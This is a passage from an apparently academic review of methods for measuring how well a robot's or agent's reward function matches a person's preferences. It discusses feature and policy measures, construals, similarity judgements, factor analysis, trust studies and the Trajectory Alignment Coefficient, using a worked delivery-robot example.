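*Supplied lists.* Suppose the person forgets near passes, much as Bond, Carlson and Keeney's business students forgot some of their objectives, and tells the assessor only that deliveries should be quick and that a spill is much worse than an extra minute. A robot that gave near passes no weight would then get a perfect free-response (FR) score. If the person were shown a list that included near passes, they would tick it, and the same robot would score 0.5. But a list can also prompt people to tick features they would never think about during a real delivery. A large gap between FR and FS may therefore mean that the person forgot something important or that the list suggested something unimportant. The assessor cannot tell which from the scores alone, but could ask the person to choose between two routes that differ only in the new feature.

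A list of n features has n(n - 1)/2 pairwise orderings, which is three for three features and 28 for the eight features of Lunar Lander. Agreement on the order therefore soon affects the score far more than agreement on the features as the list grows. If two people use the same n features in exactly opposite orders, their score is 1/n, which is 0.33 for three features and 0.13 for eight.

Orderings also ignore how much more one feature matters than another. With a near-pass weight of -1.2, the robot would rank the features as the person does and score 1 on both feature measures, but it would still take route A. The score also depends on the unit, as the cosine does. If we measured time in hours, the person and the robot would both rank an hour above a spill and a spill above a near pass, and the score would rise from 0.71 to 1 without any change in the robot. The question should therefore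 state the amounts, such as "one more minute or one more near pass".

*Random answers.* Bored or tired participants may answer carelessly, even though they don't have to guess what they want. Someone who ticks all three features and orders them at random would score 0.52 on average against the robot's reward. Coin flips would score 0.50 on pairwise choices, and a random route would score 0.62 as a demonstration. To correct for chance, we can subtract the chance score from the robot's score and divide the result by 1 minus the chance score. The robot's scores then fall from 0.71, 0.67 and 0.86 to 0.41, 0.33 and 0.63.

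With so few questions, even the corrected scores are weak evidence, because random answers would match the robot's on at least two of three pairs half the time, but on at least 20 of 30 pairs only about 5% of the time. Asking a person to rank a whole set of trajectories yields many comparisons at once, and the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient of Muslimani and colleagues scores a reward against such a ranking.

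*Poor planning.* Sanneman and Shah note that even people who understand every feature and weight may fail to turn them into an optimal plan. Bıyık and colleagues point out that demonstrations are often hard to carry out, particularly when a robot has many joints to control. If the person means to show route B but takes a wrong turn and needs 14 minutes, the demonstration returns -14 under the agent's reward. The score drops from 0.86 to 0.29, although the person's wishes have not changed. Pairwise choices are less vulnerable because the person only has to recognise a good route. If agreement on choices is good but the demonstration is poor, the assessor should show the person their demonstration next to a better version before concluding that they want something else.

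Longer reward functions make such problems more likely. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) applied a suite of these assessments and found that when rewards had more features, people understood them less well and reported a higher workload. The study tested understanding, but answering questions about one's own preferences over many features may also be tiring. A lower score for a complex agent is therefore weak evidence that it is less aligned than a simple one.

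### Adding the scores together

The composites combine these faults, and their totals can rank agents in the wrong order. The table varies only the robot's near-pass weight and uses the corrected demonstration score.

| Robot's near-pass weight | FR and FS (each) | PE | BD | C (maximum 4) | Route taken | Person's regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| -1 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.86 | 2.95 | A | 8 |
| -1.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.94 | 3.61 | A | 8 |
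| -4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | B | 0 |
| -100 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1 | 3.10 | B | 0 |

The robot with a weight of -1.2 scores 3.61 and takes the wrong route, while the robot with a weight of -100 scores 3.10 and takes the best one. The total, C, counts the order of the features twice, through FR and FS, while the disagreement that leads to the wrong route shows up only as one wrong pair out of three. Splitting C into F and P helps somewhat. The robot with a weight of -1.2 has a perfect F of 2 and a P of 1.61, against 1.43 and 1.67 for the other robot. P therefore ranks the two correctly, but a gap of 0.06 is small for a regret of 8. Sanneman later checked the division into features and policies with a factor analysis, but even a sound division would not make the sum a good guide to regret.

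### When the person has a different picture of the task

So far the person and the robot have used the same three features and known the same routes. Real people work from a simplified picture of a task, which Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) call a construal in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Their example is someone who stands in a bike lane without realising it is one. An observer who assumes that this person knows about the lane might conclude that the person wants to be hit by a bicycle.

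Standard methods for inferring a reward R from a path ζ make the same mistake when they estimate P(R | ζ), because they assume the person knows which moves are possible. Rane and colleagues instead estimate P(R, T̃ | ζ), where T̃ is the person's construal, meaning their own idea of what each move would do. The method evaluates how likely the observed path is under each pair of reward and construal.

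They also give an upper bound on how much performance can suffer when the observer ignores construals:

gap ≤ γ × |R|max / (1 - γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃ for any move)

Here |R|max is the largest reward in absolute value and T describes what the moves really do. The bound grows quickly as γ approaches 1 and is often too large to be informative. If γ = 0.9, rewards lie between -1 and 1, and the person is completely wrong about one move, then the difference is 2 and the bound is 180. But the totals of any two policies can differ by at most 20, because every total lies between -10 and 10.

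The experiment is more persuasive. A simulated walker crosses grids with a pink goal, a yellow goal and several three-by-three blocks. The walker can pass through the lighter blue squares in the blocks, called notches, but walkers who haven't understood this treat every block as solid. In the hardest case, such a walker prefers the pink goal but can reach it without notches in only one of three grids, so it goes to the yellow goal in the other two. The method that infers only rewards wrongly identifies yellow as the preferred goal, with high confidence, while the method that also infers the construal correctly identifies pink.

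Rane and colleagues then showed the same paths to 100 people and asked whether each walker had understood the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hardest case, 70% identified the preference correctly, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. Participants' answers correlated at 0.970 with those of the joint method and at 0.757 with those of the reward-only method. Both correlations rest on four cases, so the difference is weak evidence. The instructions also told participants that walkers might overlook the notches and would always choose their preferred goal if they thought they could reach it. The 70% therefore measures how well people reason about a misunderstanding once they have been told it is possible. An assessor who has never thought of the possibility may do worse.

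The same problem can make a well-aligned delivery robot look misaligned. Suppose the building has a goods entrance that allows an eight-minute route with no near passes or spills. The robot knows this route and takes it, and it is also the best route under the person's weights. The person has never heard of the goods entrance and demonstrates route B. The demonstration loses 2 of a possible 8 points under the robot's reward and scores 0.75. That is lower than the 0.86 of the original robot, which took a route the person hated. The assessor can avoid this by asking whether the person knew the option existed, as Rane and colleagues asked about the notches.

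The robot and the person can also use the same word for different concepts. Suppose the robot counts a near pass whenever it comes within a metre of someone, while the person counts only passes that force someone to step aside. Both would list "near passes", and any coder would record a match. If only one of the three near passes on route A forces anyone to step aside, the person's return for A is 6 × (-1) + 1 × (-4) = -10, the same as for B. The regret then falls from 8 to zero, although no weight has changed. Before comparing weights, the assessor should therefore show the person a few clips and ask which of them contain a near pass.

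### Asking which behaviours are alike

People may also use features they cannot name. One way to study these is to ask them which behaviours seem similar. If two drives look different on a map but a person considers them alike, the differences probably don't matter much to that person.

Bobu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SIRL*, showed people three robot trajectories at a time and asked which two were most similar. They used the answers to train a neural network that turns each trajectory into a list of numbers, with similar lists for trajectories people considered alike. In simulations with four known features, they measured the network's feature prediction error by freezing the network, fitting a linear formula to predict the features from its numbers, and calculating the average squared error on new trajectories. With enough answers, the network predicted the features better than networks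 trained on preferences or without human input. Networks trained on preferences were often worse than random ones, perhaps because they had learned features that just happened to correlate with the preferred trajectories.

The results with real people were weaker. Ten participants each answered 100 similarity questions about a robot arm carrying a mug near a table and a laptop. The network trained on their answers was twice as predictive of the two true features as a random one, and it helped predict the preferences of people whose answers had not been used to train it. But the researchers had told participants which two features mattered, and they acknowledge that they had almost "engineered" people's representations. Some participants also struggled when both features changed at once. Deciding which change matters more is partly a judgement about how to weight the features, so similarity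 questions may not be entirely neutral between preferences.

Calculating the feature prediction error requires the true features, which an assessor doesn't have for a real person. Representational similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the person's similarity ratings with the agent's similarities. The assessor asks the person to rate the similarity of every pair of items, calculates the agent's similarities for the same pairs, and computes the Spearman correlation between the two sets, which compares only the order of the values. *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026) uses this method to compare neural networks with human judgements and brain recordings, although the networks' units have no direct counterparts in the human data.

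For the delivery robot, we can measure the distance between two routes by the differences in their feature totals. Routes A and B differ by four minutes and three near passes, which gives a distance of √(4² + 3²) = 5. The distance is 2.4 between A and C and 5.2 between B and C. The robot therefore treats A and C as the most similar pair, followed by A and B. Suppose the person thinks mainly about spills and considers A and B most similar, followed by A and C, with B and C last for both. If d is the difference in rank for a pair and m is the number of pairs, the Spearman correlation is

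ρ = 1 - 6Σd² / (m(m² - 1)) = 1 - 6 × (1 + 1 + 0) / (3 × 8) = 0.5

Three pairs are far too few for a real assessment because, without ties, ρ can take only four values. But the number of pairs grows quickly with the number of items, and *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) notes that early work with pairwise judgements scaled poorly for this reason.

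*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides the most direct evidence that an agent learns values better when it judges similarity as people do. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper. Two hundred people each rated 140 of the 1,225 possible pairs for similarity, and the ratings were averaged. Other participants scored the actions for morality and nine other qualities, including fairness, honesty and enjoyability. The researchers then gave a simple learning program the similarities computed by one of 20 language models, all from 2024 or earlier. The program learned by trial and error from 25 of the actions, then had to choose among the other 25 without further feedback.

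Programs whose similarities matched the human ones more closely chose more moral actions in the second stage, with a correlation of 0.63. Across the ten qualities, the correlation was between 0.23 and 0.63 for all but difficulty, where it was -0.24. Wynn and colleagues suspect this is because people differ on what counts as difficult. Agreement on how the new actions resembled the learned ones mattered most. For morality, it had a correlation of 0.77 with performance, compared with 0.50 for agreement on the learned actions alone. To find out whether a robot will behave well in a new neighbourhood, an assessor should therefore ask people to compare familiar routes with new ones.

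As a control, Wynn and colleagues rewarded the program for choosing long descriptions. Similarities based on length should then have beaten the human ones. They did during learning, with average scores of 80 against 70, but on new actions the human similarities scored slightly higher, 48 against 44. The researchers attribute this to a few unlucky splits of the actions. The main result does not depend on this control, but the reversal on new actions leaves some doubt about how specific the benefit is to human values.

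The highest agreement of any model with the human similarities was 0.40. Whether that is low depends on how well people agree with one another. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) randomly splits its participants into two groups and uses the agreement between the groups as an upper bound for the models. If the two groups had a correlation of only 0.5, a model at 0.4 would be doing well.

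An average over many people may misrepresent the one person a robot serves. *Alignment of visual brain encoding models with individual perceptual similarity judgments* (2026) compares models with each of eight participants' judgements separately. Separate comparisons require more work from each person. At 140 pairs per survey, one person would need almost nine surveys to rate all of Wynn and colleagues' pairs. An assessor with one customer would have to use fewer routes, perhaps 15, which make 105 pairs.

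Even perfect agreement on similarities would not show what the person values. If we reversed the sign of every weight, the robot would seek out near passes and spills, but the distances between its routes would stay the same. Wynn and colleagues therefore describe representational alignment as helpful but not sufficient. It is most useful alongside the pairwise choices, because it can help explain a disagreement. If the person and the robot agree on which routes are alike but choose differently, the weights are the likely cause. If they also disagree about which routes are alike, the robot may lack a feature the person cares about, and adjusting its existing weights may not be enough.

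## Do the four measures capture what they claim to?

A person's score on the four measures could reflect map-reading skill or patience as well as agreement with the agent. Sanneman and Shah (2023), in *Validating metrics for reward alignment in human-autonomy teaming*, checked the measures with a human-subject experiment followed by a factor analysis. According to the abstract of Sanneman's thesis from the same year, the analysis indicated that reward alignment has two components, feature alignment and policy alignment.

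Factor analysis looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. Suppose pupils take tests in algebra, geometry, spelling and reading. If those who do well in algebra also tend to do well in geometry, and good spellers tend to be good readers, but the maths results barely predict the language results, then two hidden abilities would explain the pattern. The analyst writes each score as

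score = loading₁ × factor₁ + loading₂ × factor₂ + remainder

where the remainder is specific to that test. If scores and factors are standardised and the factors are uncorrelated, a loading near 1 or -1 means that the score follows the factor closely, and a loading near 0 means that it hardly does. The calculation doesn't name the factors. The analyst names them after seeing which tests load on each.

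The two-component finding is more credible because Sanneman and Shah had already divided the measures into a feature pair and a policy pair in 2021, so they didn't have to devise an explanation after seeing the factors. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) report in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* that the policy measures had the weaker loadings. They think poor planning is the likely cause.

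### Four scores are few for two factors

Four measures have only six correlations between them. An exploratory factor analysis lets every measure load on every factor, so two factors require eight loadings. One of these is arbitrary, because the analyst can rotate the factors without changing the fit. That leaves seven unknowns and six numbers to work them out from, so many different sets of loadings can fit equally well. For p measures and k factors, the number of correlations left over to test the model is

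((p - k)² - (p + k)) / 2

which is -1 for four measures and two factors, and 1 for five measures. *EFA population example* (2021), a worked example with six variables and two factors, has 4.

A confirmatory analysis needs less data because the analyst decides beforehand which measure belongs to which factor. It has five unknowns here, namely four loadings and the correlation between the factors. The data can then contradict the model in one way. If r is a correlation between two measures, the model requires

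r(FR, PE) × r(FS, BD) = r(FR, BD) × r(FS, PE)

where FR is free response, FS feature sub-selection, PE preference elicitation and BD best demonstration. Even this works only if the two factors are correlated. Otherwise all four of these correlations are zero and the equation holds whatever the loadings are.

Principal-components analysis avoids the shortage of data because it only summarises the scores. It finds the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, then the one that varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on. The encyclopedia entry *Factor Analysis* contrasts these sums, which anyone can compute from the scores, with common factors, which are assumed to influence the scores. Sanneman's abstract mixes the two methods' terms, saying that a "factor analysis" indicates "components". If these are principal components, they show that two numbers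 summarise the four scores well, but not that people have two kinds of alignment.

### Two kinds of alignment or two kinds of question

Even if the analysis were perfect, the two components might reflect how the assessor asks the questions. Both feature measures use questions about features and share a scoring formula, while both policy measures use trajectories. Someone who reads maps badly could score poorly on both policy measures even if their wishes closely match the agent's.

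Suppose the correlation is 0.6 between measures in the same pair and 0.2 between measures in different pairs. A principal-components analysis would find two components that account for 80% of the variance, but two quite different explanations fit these correlations exactly.

| Explanation | Correlation within a pair | Correlation across pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Two kinds of alignment, correlated at 1/3, each with loadings of 0.775 | 0.775² = 0.6 | 0.775² × 1/3 = 0.2 |
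| One kind of alignment (loadings of 0.447) plus a separate skill for each question format (loadings of 0.632) | 0.447² + 0.632² = 0.6 | 0.447² = 0.2 |

More participants would make the correlations more precise but would not help anyone choose between the explanations.

*A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction* (Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) has a version of this problem too, despite having much more data. Its questionnaire is about how well aligned a system seems to its user, not how well the system's reward matches the user's. About 600 people each saw one of six scenarios, such as a ride in an autonomous car, and rated 106 statements about it. After removing careless responses, the researchers chose two factors, although two standard rules for counting factors gave six and eight. One factor concerns whether the system seems to understand what matters to the user,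 and the other whether it seems to act accordingly. The two-factor model also fitted a new sample of 259 people well.

However, all five statements in the final behaviour factor are negative, such as "led me away from what I wanted", while all eight in the understanding factor are positive. Someone who agrees with every statement therefore scores high on understanding and, once the negative answers are reversed, low on behaviour. This habit alone would lower the correlation between the factors. The behaviour factor originally included one positive statement, about being able to influence the system, but its loading in the new sample was only 0.27 and the researchers removed it. That statement also covered a different subject from the others, so its positive wording may not explain the low loading.

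Hegemann and colleagues also ran a check that would suit the four measures. They randomly assigned people to see a car make either a careful or a risky left turn. Behaviour scores differed between the groups by 0.81 standard deviations, and understanding scores by 0.24. A general habit of agreeing can't explain these differences, since it should be equally common in both groups. Scores on the behaviour statements clearly depend on how the car behaves, whether or not the understanding statements measure something separate.

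To separate question format from kind of alignment, an assessor would need more measures of each kind, including some that swap the formats. For example, the assessor could ask about features by showing one pair of clips that differ by a single near pass and another pair that differ by one extra minute, then asking which difference matters more. A question about policy could be verbal: "Should the robot take four minutes longer to avoid three near passes?" If answers to the clip question correlated most strongly with the tick-list scores, the components would probably reflect kinds of alignment. If they correlated most strongly with the choices between trajectories, format would be the better explanation.

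Repeating the experiment in new domains would show whether the split depends on one kind of map or task. Another useful study would measure people first and then have them work with the agent. If the feature and policy scores each predicted something about the team's later performance that the other did not, assessors would have a practical reason to keep both, even if the cause of the split remained unclear.

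### What the measures showed in use

Sanneman and colleagues used one measure of each kind to test how well people understood a reward function in two new domains. Participants saw a heat map that summarised the function in one to eight regions, then ranked features by importance and demonstrated the best path. The researchers scored each demonstration by dividing its loss by the range from the best path to the worst, which avoids the fault in the 2021 formula.

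The researchers varied how misleading the maps were. They measured this as distortion, the average squared error someone would make in predicting rewards from the map. If the measures work, scores should fall as distortion rises. In the grid task, each square had a reward between -1 and 1 and participants plotted a path from start to goal. In the colour task, they collected coloured samples whose value depended on how much blue they contained. The analysis included 45 people in each task.

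| Reward function | Feature ranking and distortion: correlation | Best demonstration and distortion: correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, rewards fall with distance from one square | -0.97 | -0.63 |
| Grid, random rewards | -0.83 | -0.68 |
| Colours, reward changes smoothly with blue | -0.47 | Weak, not significant |
| Colours, reward changes in jumps | -0.40 | Weak, not significant |

The feature measure worked in all four cases, but this was a fairly easy test because people ranked the features by importance after seeing a map of the rewards. The policy measure failed in the colour task, and Sanneman and colleagues offer two explanations. The map showed colours in a separate chart, so people had to translate it before they could plan a path. Some participants also found the best path by guessing, even when the map was useless, so an assessor should choose a task in which random paths score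 badly.

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* also compared ways of explaining a reward. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well however many features the reward had, but full or nearly full information came with a higher workload. Abstractions, which group related features, supported understanding better than any other approach except direct information. For a delivery robot, an abstraction might combine near passes, blocked pavements and loud braking into "disturbing people". When the reward was complex, abstractions also came with a lower workload and better ratings from participants.

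In these experiments, measured understanding fell as reward functions got longer. A valid measure should show such a drop, but the 2021 feature formula would produce some of it even if people were just as accurate on each comparison. Suppose someone ticks every feature and gets two thirds of the pairwise orderings right. With three features they share 5 of 7 items with the agent and score 0.71. With nine features they share 33 of 57 and score 0.58. A study that varies the number of features should therefore also report the share of orderings that people get right. Workload also rose with the number of features, and because that result doesn't depend on this formula, it is stronger evidence that long reward functions are hard for people.

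### Matching weights and trust

If people don't care whether a robot shares their weights, a valid measure of feature alignment would have little practical use. Bhat and Shi (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction*, tested whether matching the weights makes a difference. Students controlled a simulated soldier who searched 40 buildings for gunmen. At each building, a robot adviser recommended whether to send in an armoured robot first. Sending it took about 15 seconds, and meeting a gunman without it reduced the soldier's health by 5 points. The reward had two features, health and time, and participants decided for themselves how to weigh them.

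Each person completed three missions, each with a different adviser. The non-learner assumed that the person shared its weights. The non-adaptive learner estimated the person's weights from their choices but used them only to predict the person's trust and behaviour, while still basing its advice on its own weights. The adaptive learner adopted the estimated weights as its own. In the first experiment, with 30 people, learning started from a good guess based on data from earlier participants. In the second, with 24 people, it started with all weights equally likely.

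| Average result | Non-learner | Non-adaptive learner | Adaptive learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good starting guess** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 36.0 | 35.3 | 36.0 |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 36.9 | 34.5 | 39.0 |
| Team performance | 61.5 | 60.3 | 55.8 |
| **No starting guess** | | | |
| Trust (0 to 1) | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.65 |
| Advice followed, out of 40 | 28.2 | 28.7 | 35.6 |
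| Workload (0 to 100) | 38.2 | 39.8 | 31.1 |
| Team performance | 45.9 | 49.1 | 51.6 |

Without a good starting guess, adapting to the person significantly raised trust and lowered workload. With a good guess, adapting made no significant difference to either, and participants were less willing to rely on the adaptive learner than on the non-learner (3.70 against 4.34 on a seven-point scale). Bhat and Shi suggest that the adaptive learner's small adjustments may have made it seem less predictable. The non-learner with a good guess also earned more trust than the adaptive learner without one. This comparison is loose because it is between different groups of people, but it suggests that the average weights of similar people can be a good substitute for an individual's hidden ones. An average would be less useful for a more varied group, though, as all the participants were students at one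 university, and Bhat and Shi expect most people to care more about health than time in this task.

Team performance did not differ significantly in either experiment. The score combined remaining health and time, using the weights participants stated before each mission. In the second experiment, the adaptive learner outscored the non-learner by about a third of a standard deviation, too small a difference to detect reliably with 24 participants. *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024), which presents the second experiment again alongside a simulation, adds that participants usually had enough information to decide for themselves. They acted in much the same way whatever the robot advised. Misaligned weights could harm a person much more when the robot acts on its own, as when a delivery robot chooses its route.

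The simulation shows why a difference in weights sometimes has no effect on trust. Meeting a threat without protection reduces health by 10 units, and sending the armoured robot takes 10 units of time. If health has weight w and time has weight 1 - w, protection at a single site is worthwhile only when the probability of a threat exceeds (1 - w)/w. This threshold is 43% for w = 0.7 and 100% for w = 0.5, and protection is never worthwhile for w = 0.3. A robot with w = 0.5 therefore gives good advice to a person with w = 0.3, and simulated people with that weight trusted it as much as they trusted an adaptive robot. A person with w = 0.7 is equally far from the robot in weights but gets bad advice at every site where the risk is above 43%. Simulated people with this weight lost trust in the robot, especially when threats were common.

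Trust could also be low when the weights matched. If the simulated person and the robot were both extremely cautious and threats were rare, the robot kept recommending protection, as the person's own weights required. But the simulated person judged each recommendation by its outcome, and since most buildings were empty, the precaution usually looked like a waste of time. This result depends on a rule for updating trust that the researchers wrote into the simulation. Real people who judge advice by its results would make the same mistake, and an assessor who used trust in place of the hidden reward would penalise the robot for doing what those people wanted.

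## Scoring a reward function against a person's rankings

The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient (TAC), which Muslimani and colleagues introduced in 2025, scores how well a reward function reproduces a person's ranking of trajectories. Ranking 12 trajectories from best to worst, for example, gives 66 pairwise comparisons. A score of 1 means the two orders are the same, -1 means they are reversed, and random rankings average 0. The person only has to judge behaviour, so TAC can be computed without knowing the person's true reward.

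### From a ranking to a score

The assessor works in four steps:

1. Collect trajectories that start from the same state and show clearly different behaviour.
2. Ask the person to rank them, with ties if they like.
3. Calculate each trajectory's return from the agent's reward function and discount factor, and rank the trajectories by return.
4. Compare the two rankings pair by pair, using a statistic called Kendall's tau-b:

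TAC = (P - Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀))

P is the number of pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, and Q is the number in opposite orders. X₀ is the number of pairs with equal returns that the person does not tie, and Y₀ is the number of pairs with different returns that the person ties.

For the delivery robot, the person's order is B, A, C and the robot's is A, B, C. Only A and B are reversed, so TAC is (2 - 1)/3 = 0.33. Without ties, TAC is always twice the share of matching pairs minus 1, so it contains the same information as the preference elicitation score of 0.67 and equals that score after the correction for chance.

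Ties can change the score a good deal. Suppose the person can't decide between A and C, whose returns of -18 and -19 are close. Then P, Q and Y₀ are all 1, and the robot's score falls to 0. Even a robot with the person's exact weights would score only 2/√(2 × 3) = 0.82, because its returns for A and C differ.

Ties matter when people give ratings instead of a ranking. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor, 2026), participants rated one trajectory at a time and reported a low workload. But if someone divides 12 trajectories evenly among "bad", "neutral" and "good", 18 of the 66 pairs are tied, and a reward that gives every trajectory a different return cannot score above 0.85. The assessor can avoid this limit by leaving out the tied pairs.

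Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car that can complete its trip (a return of 10), stay parked (0) or crash (-50). Their set also includes a gamble with a 90% chance of completing the trip and a 10% chance of crashing, which has an average return of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (-50) = 4. The gamble has a higher return than staying parked, but most people would rather stay parked. The reward function therefore reverses their preference on one of the six pairs, so the score is (5 - 1)/6 = 0.67. Without the gamble, it would score a perfect 1, because no remaining pair would test how it treats risk.

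The choice of trajectories therefore largely determines which errors in a reward function TAC can detect. If every sampled delivery uses empty streets, TAC cannot detect a poor near-pass weight. Muslimani and colleagues suggest taking trajectories from partly trained agents, which behave badly in various ways, or from human demonstrations.

### Changes that should not affect the score

A good score should not change when a designer rewrites the reward function without changing what the agent does. For example, multiplying every reward by the same positive number keeps the returns in the same order, so a score based on that order stays the same.

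Adding a constant to every step's reward is also harmless in a task that never ends. With a discount factor γ below 1, a constant β adds β/(1 - γ) to every return. Muslimani and colleagues prove their theorem on rescaling for this case. But deliveries end, and some take longer than others. If we treat each minute as a step and add 2 points per minute, the robot's returns for A, B and C become 3, 10 and -6. The order now matches the person's, and the score rises to 1. But the robot now earns 1 point for each extra minute, so it would do best to drive around forever. The score doesn't reflect this because the set contains no endless drive. Knox's lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, limit the safe use of such constants to tasks where all trajectories from a given state have the same length.

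Potential-based shaping is guaranteed to leave the score unchanged only if the compared trajectories share a starting state or the same mix of starting states, as with rankings earlier. Suppose the potential is again minus the number of blocks left, and the person compares route B, which starts seven blocks away, with a quiet six-minute delivery that starts two blocks away. Shaping raises the robot's return for route B from -10 to -3 and its return for the quiet delivery from -6 to -4. This reverses the comparison, although the robot would drive exactly as before from either starting point.

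### Choosing between two reward functions

Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the score helps designers by asking 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose the better of two reward functions in Hungry-Thirsty, a simulated world of 16 squares. The agent should spend as much time as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and it becomes thirsty at random. Each reward function consists of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

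It is difficult to compare reward functions by looking at their numbers. One pair was (0, 0, 10, 10) and (-0.05, 0.2, 1, 1). Agents trained with the first were not hungry for about 50 of the 200 steps on average, and agents trained with the second for fewer than 2. Every participant could watch 12 trajectories, ordered by a "domain expert's" ranking, and made choices under three conditions.

| Help provided | Better reward function chosen | Workload (1 to 7) |
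|---|---|---|
| The two reward functions only | 65% | 3.19 |
| Also the TAC of each | 93% | 1.96 |
| Also a plot comparing the rankings | 95% | 1.83 |

Both conditions with TAC were significantly better than the first on both measures. Participants took roughly half as long with TAC, but the difference was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The measured times also excluded the time an expert would need to rank the trajectories. Three participants chose correctly every time without any help.

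The researchers ranked the trajectories by the number of steps without hunger instead of asking a human expert to rank them, then used the same measure to decide which reward function had trained better agents. The study therefore shows that practitioners can use TAC to find a reward function that serves a known goal. It didn't test a hidden human reward, and a real person's ranking would contain mistakes that this one could not.

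### How many trajectories to rank

In Hungry-Thirsty, a small set of trajectories was usually enough. Muslimani and colleagues scored 54 reward functions on random sets of trajectories and correlated the scores with those from a set of 1,200. With 12 trajectories, the average correlation was 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.105 across sets, so an unlucky choice of 12 could do noticeably worse. The correlation rose to 0.93 with 25 trajectories and 0.98 with 100.

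The 66 pairs in a ranking of 12 trajectories provide less evidence than 66 independent comparisons would, because each trajectory appears in 11 pairs. The score of a reward function that ranks 12 trajectories at random has a standard deviation of 0.22, about the same as with 20 independent comparisons. The robot's 0.33 would therefore be weak evidence of alignment even with 12 routes. The person doesn't have to judge every pair, though. They can insert each new route into a sorted list by repeatedly comparing it with the middle route of the remaining section, which takes at most 33 comparisons for 12 routes and 94 for 25. This works only if their preferences are consistent, which TAC also assumes.

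The result was less encouraging on a more complex task. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write reward functions for a realistic racing game. Training each agent was resource-intensive, so they first used TAC to discard the worst five of every ten reward functions. A model that can interpret video supplied the preferences by comparing trained agents. It agreed with human experts 74% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 79% of the time.

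Ma and colleagues then checked whether a reward function with a higher TAC also produced the agent that the video model preferred. They needed about 100 comparisons before it did so clearly more often than chance. Their experiments had collected at most 40 per run, so they concluded that the filter had probably contributed little. They appear to have drawn the smaller sets of comparisons from the same 400 they were trying to predict, so a new project might need more than 100.

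In Hungry-Thirsty, 12 trajectories were enough to estimate the score that a much larger set would give. The Gran Turismo experiment instead tested whether the score could predict which agent would be better after training, which is closer to what an assessor wants to know.

Ma and colleagues also ranked clips by average reward per step instead of total reward, because their clips varied in length and races are long. Averaging can be misleading for short tasks. The delivery robot's average rewards per minute are -1.5 for route A, -1 for B and -3.2 for C, which would earn a perfect score because they match the person's order. But the robot maximises total reward, so it still takes route A.

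### Tuning weights with the score

The Lunar Lander study described earlier comes from *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, the January 2026 follow-up, and the running score that helped practitioners was TAC. Both groups could see whether their weights reproduced each of the expert's choices, so they differed only in whether they saw the summary score. Participants who saw it also reported a lower workload (2.81 against 4.07), though they still adjusted their weights an average of 44 times.

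This study did use the preferences of a real person, one of the researchers, who chose the better clip in each of 148 pairs of videos without seeing any rewards or performance figures. However, Muslimani and colleagues measured success by landings on the pad and did not report whether that person liked the resulting landers.

In this small group, low scores predicted failure more reliably than high scores predicted success. All three participants whose weights scored below 0.5 produced landers that never reached the pad. Among the eight who scored above 0.6, the landing rate ranged from 0% to 100%. Across all 11 participants, I calculate a correlation of 0.60 between score and landing rate.

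### Turning the score into a training objective

Since tuning by hand is slow, the follow-up also trains a reward model to maximise TAC directly. Standard training methods make many small changes to the weights and keep moving in whichever direction improves the objective. TAC gives them nothing to follow, because it stays constant until a pair changes order and then jumps. Muslimani and colleagues replace it with a smooth version called Soft-TAC:

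Soft-TAC = average over pairs of y × tanh(α × (G₁ - G₂))

G₁ and G₂ are the returns of the two trajectories, and y is 1 if the person prefers the first and -1 if they prefer the second. Tanh turns any number into one between -1 and 1, so each pair contributes almost 1 when the preferred trajectory has a much higher return and almost -1 when it has a much lower one. Soft-TAC gets closer to TAC as α increases. The experiments use α = 1.

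With the delivery robot's original near-pass weight of -1, B's return minus A's is -1, and tanh(-1) = -0.76. The other two pairs each contribute almost exactly 1, so Soft-TAC is 0.41. Changing the near-pass weight to -1.3 raises Soft-TAC to 0.63 but leaves TAC at 0.33. The learner can therefore use Soft-TAC to detect progress before the robot changes its route.

The usual alternative, cross-entropy, adjusts the reward to maximize the probability of the person's choices under the choice model used earlier for the log-likelihood. When a reward model strongly contradicts a person's answer, tanh is nearly flat, so Soft-TAC hardly adjusts the weights for that pair, while cross-entropy still adjusts them a lot. In a toy example with four correct answers and one wrong one, Soft-TAC largely ignored the wrong answer and learned a weight of about 2.3, while cross-entropy made little progress because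 the wrong answer kept offsetting the adjustments from the other four.

Muslimani and colleagues prove that, as α grows without limit, noise does not change which reward function is best under Soft-TAC, as long as each answer is more likely to be right than wrong and some available reward function fits all the true preferences. The second condition is strong. If the model lacks a feature the person cares about, correct answers that depend on that feature will look like errors, and Soft-TAC may ignore them as it does noise.

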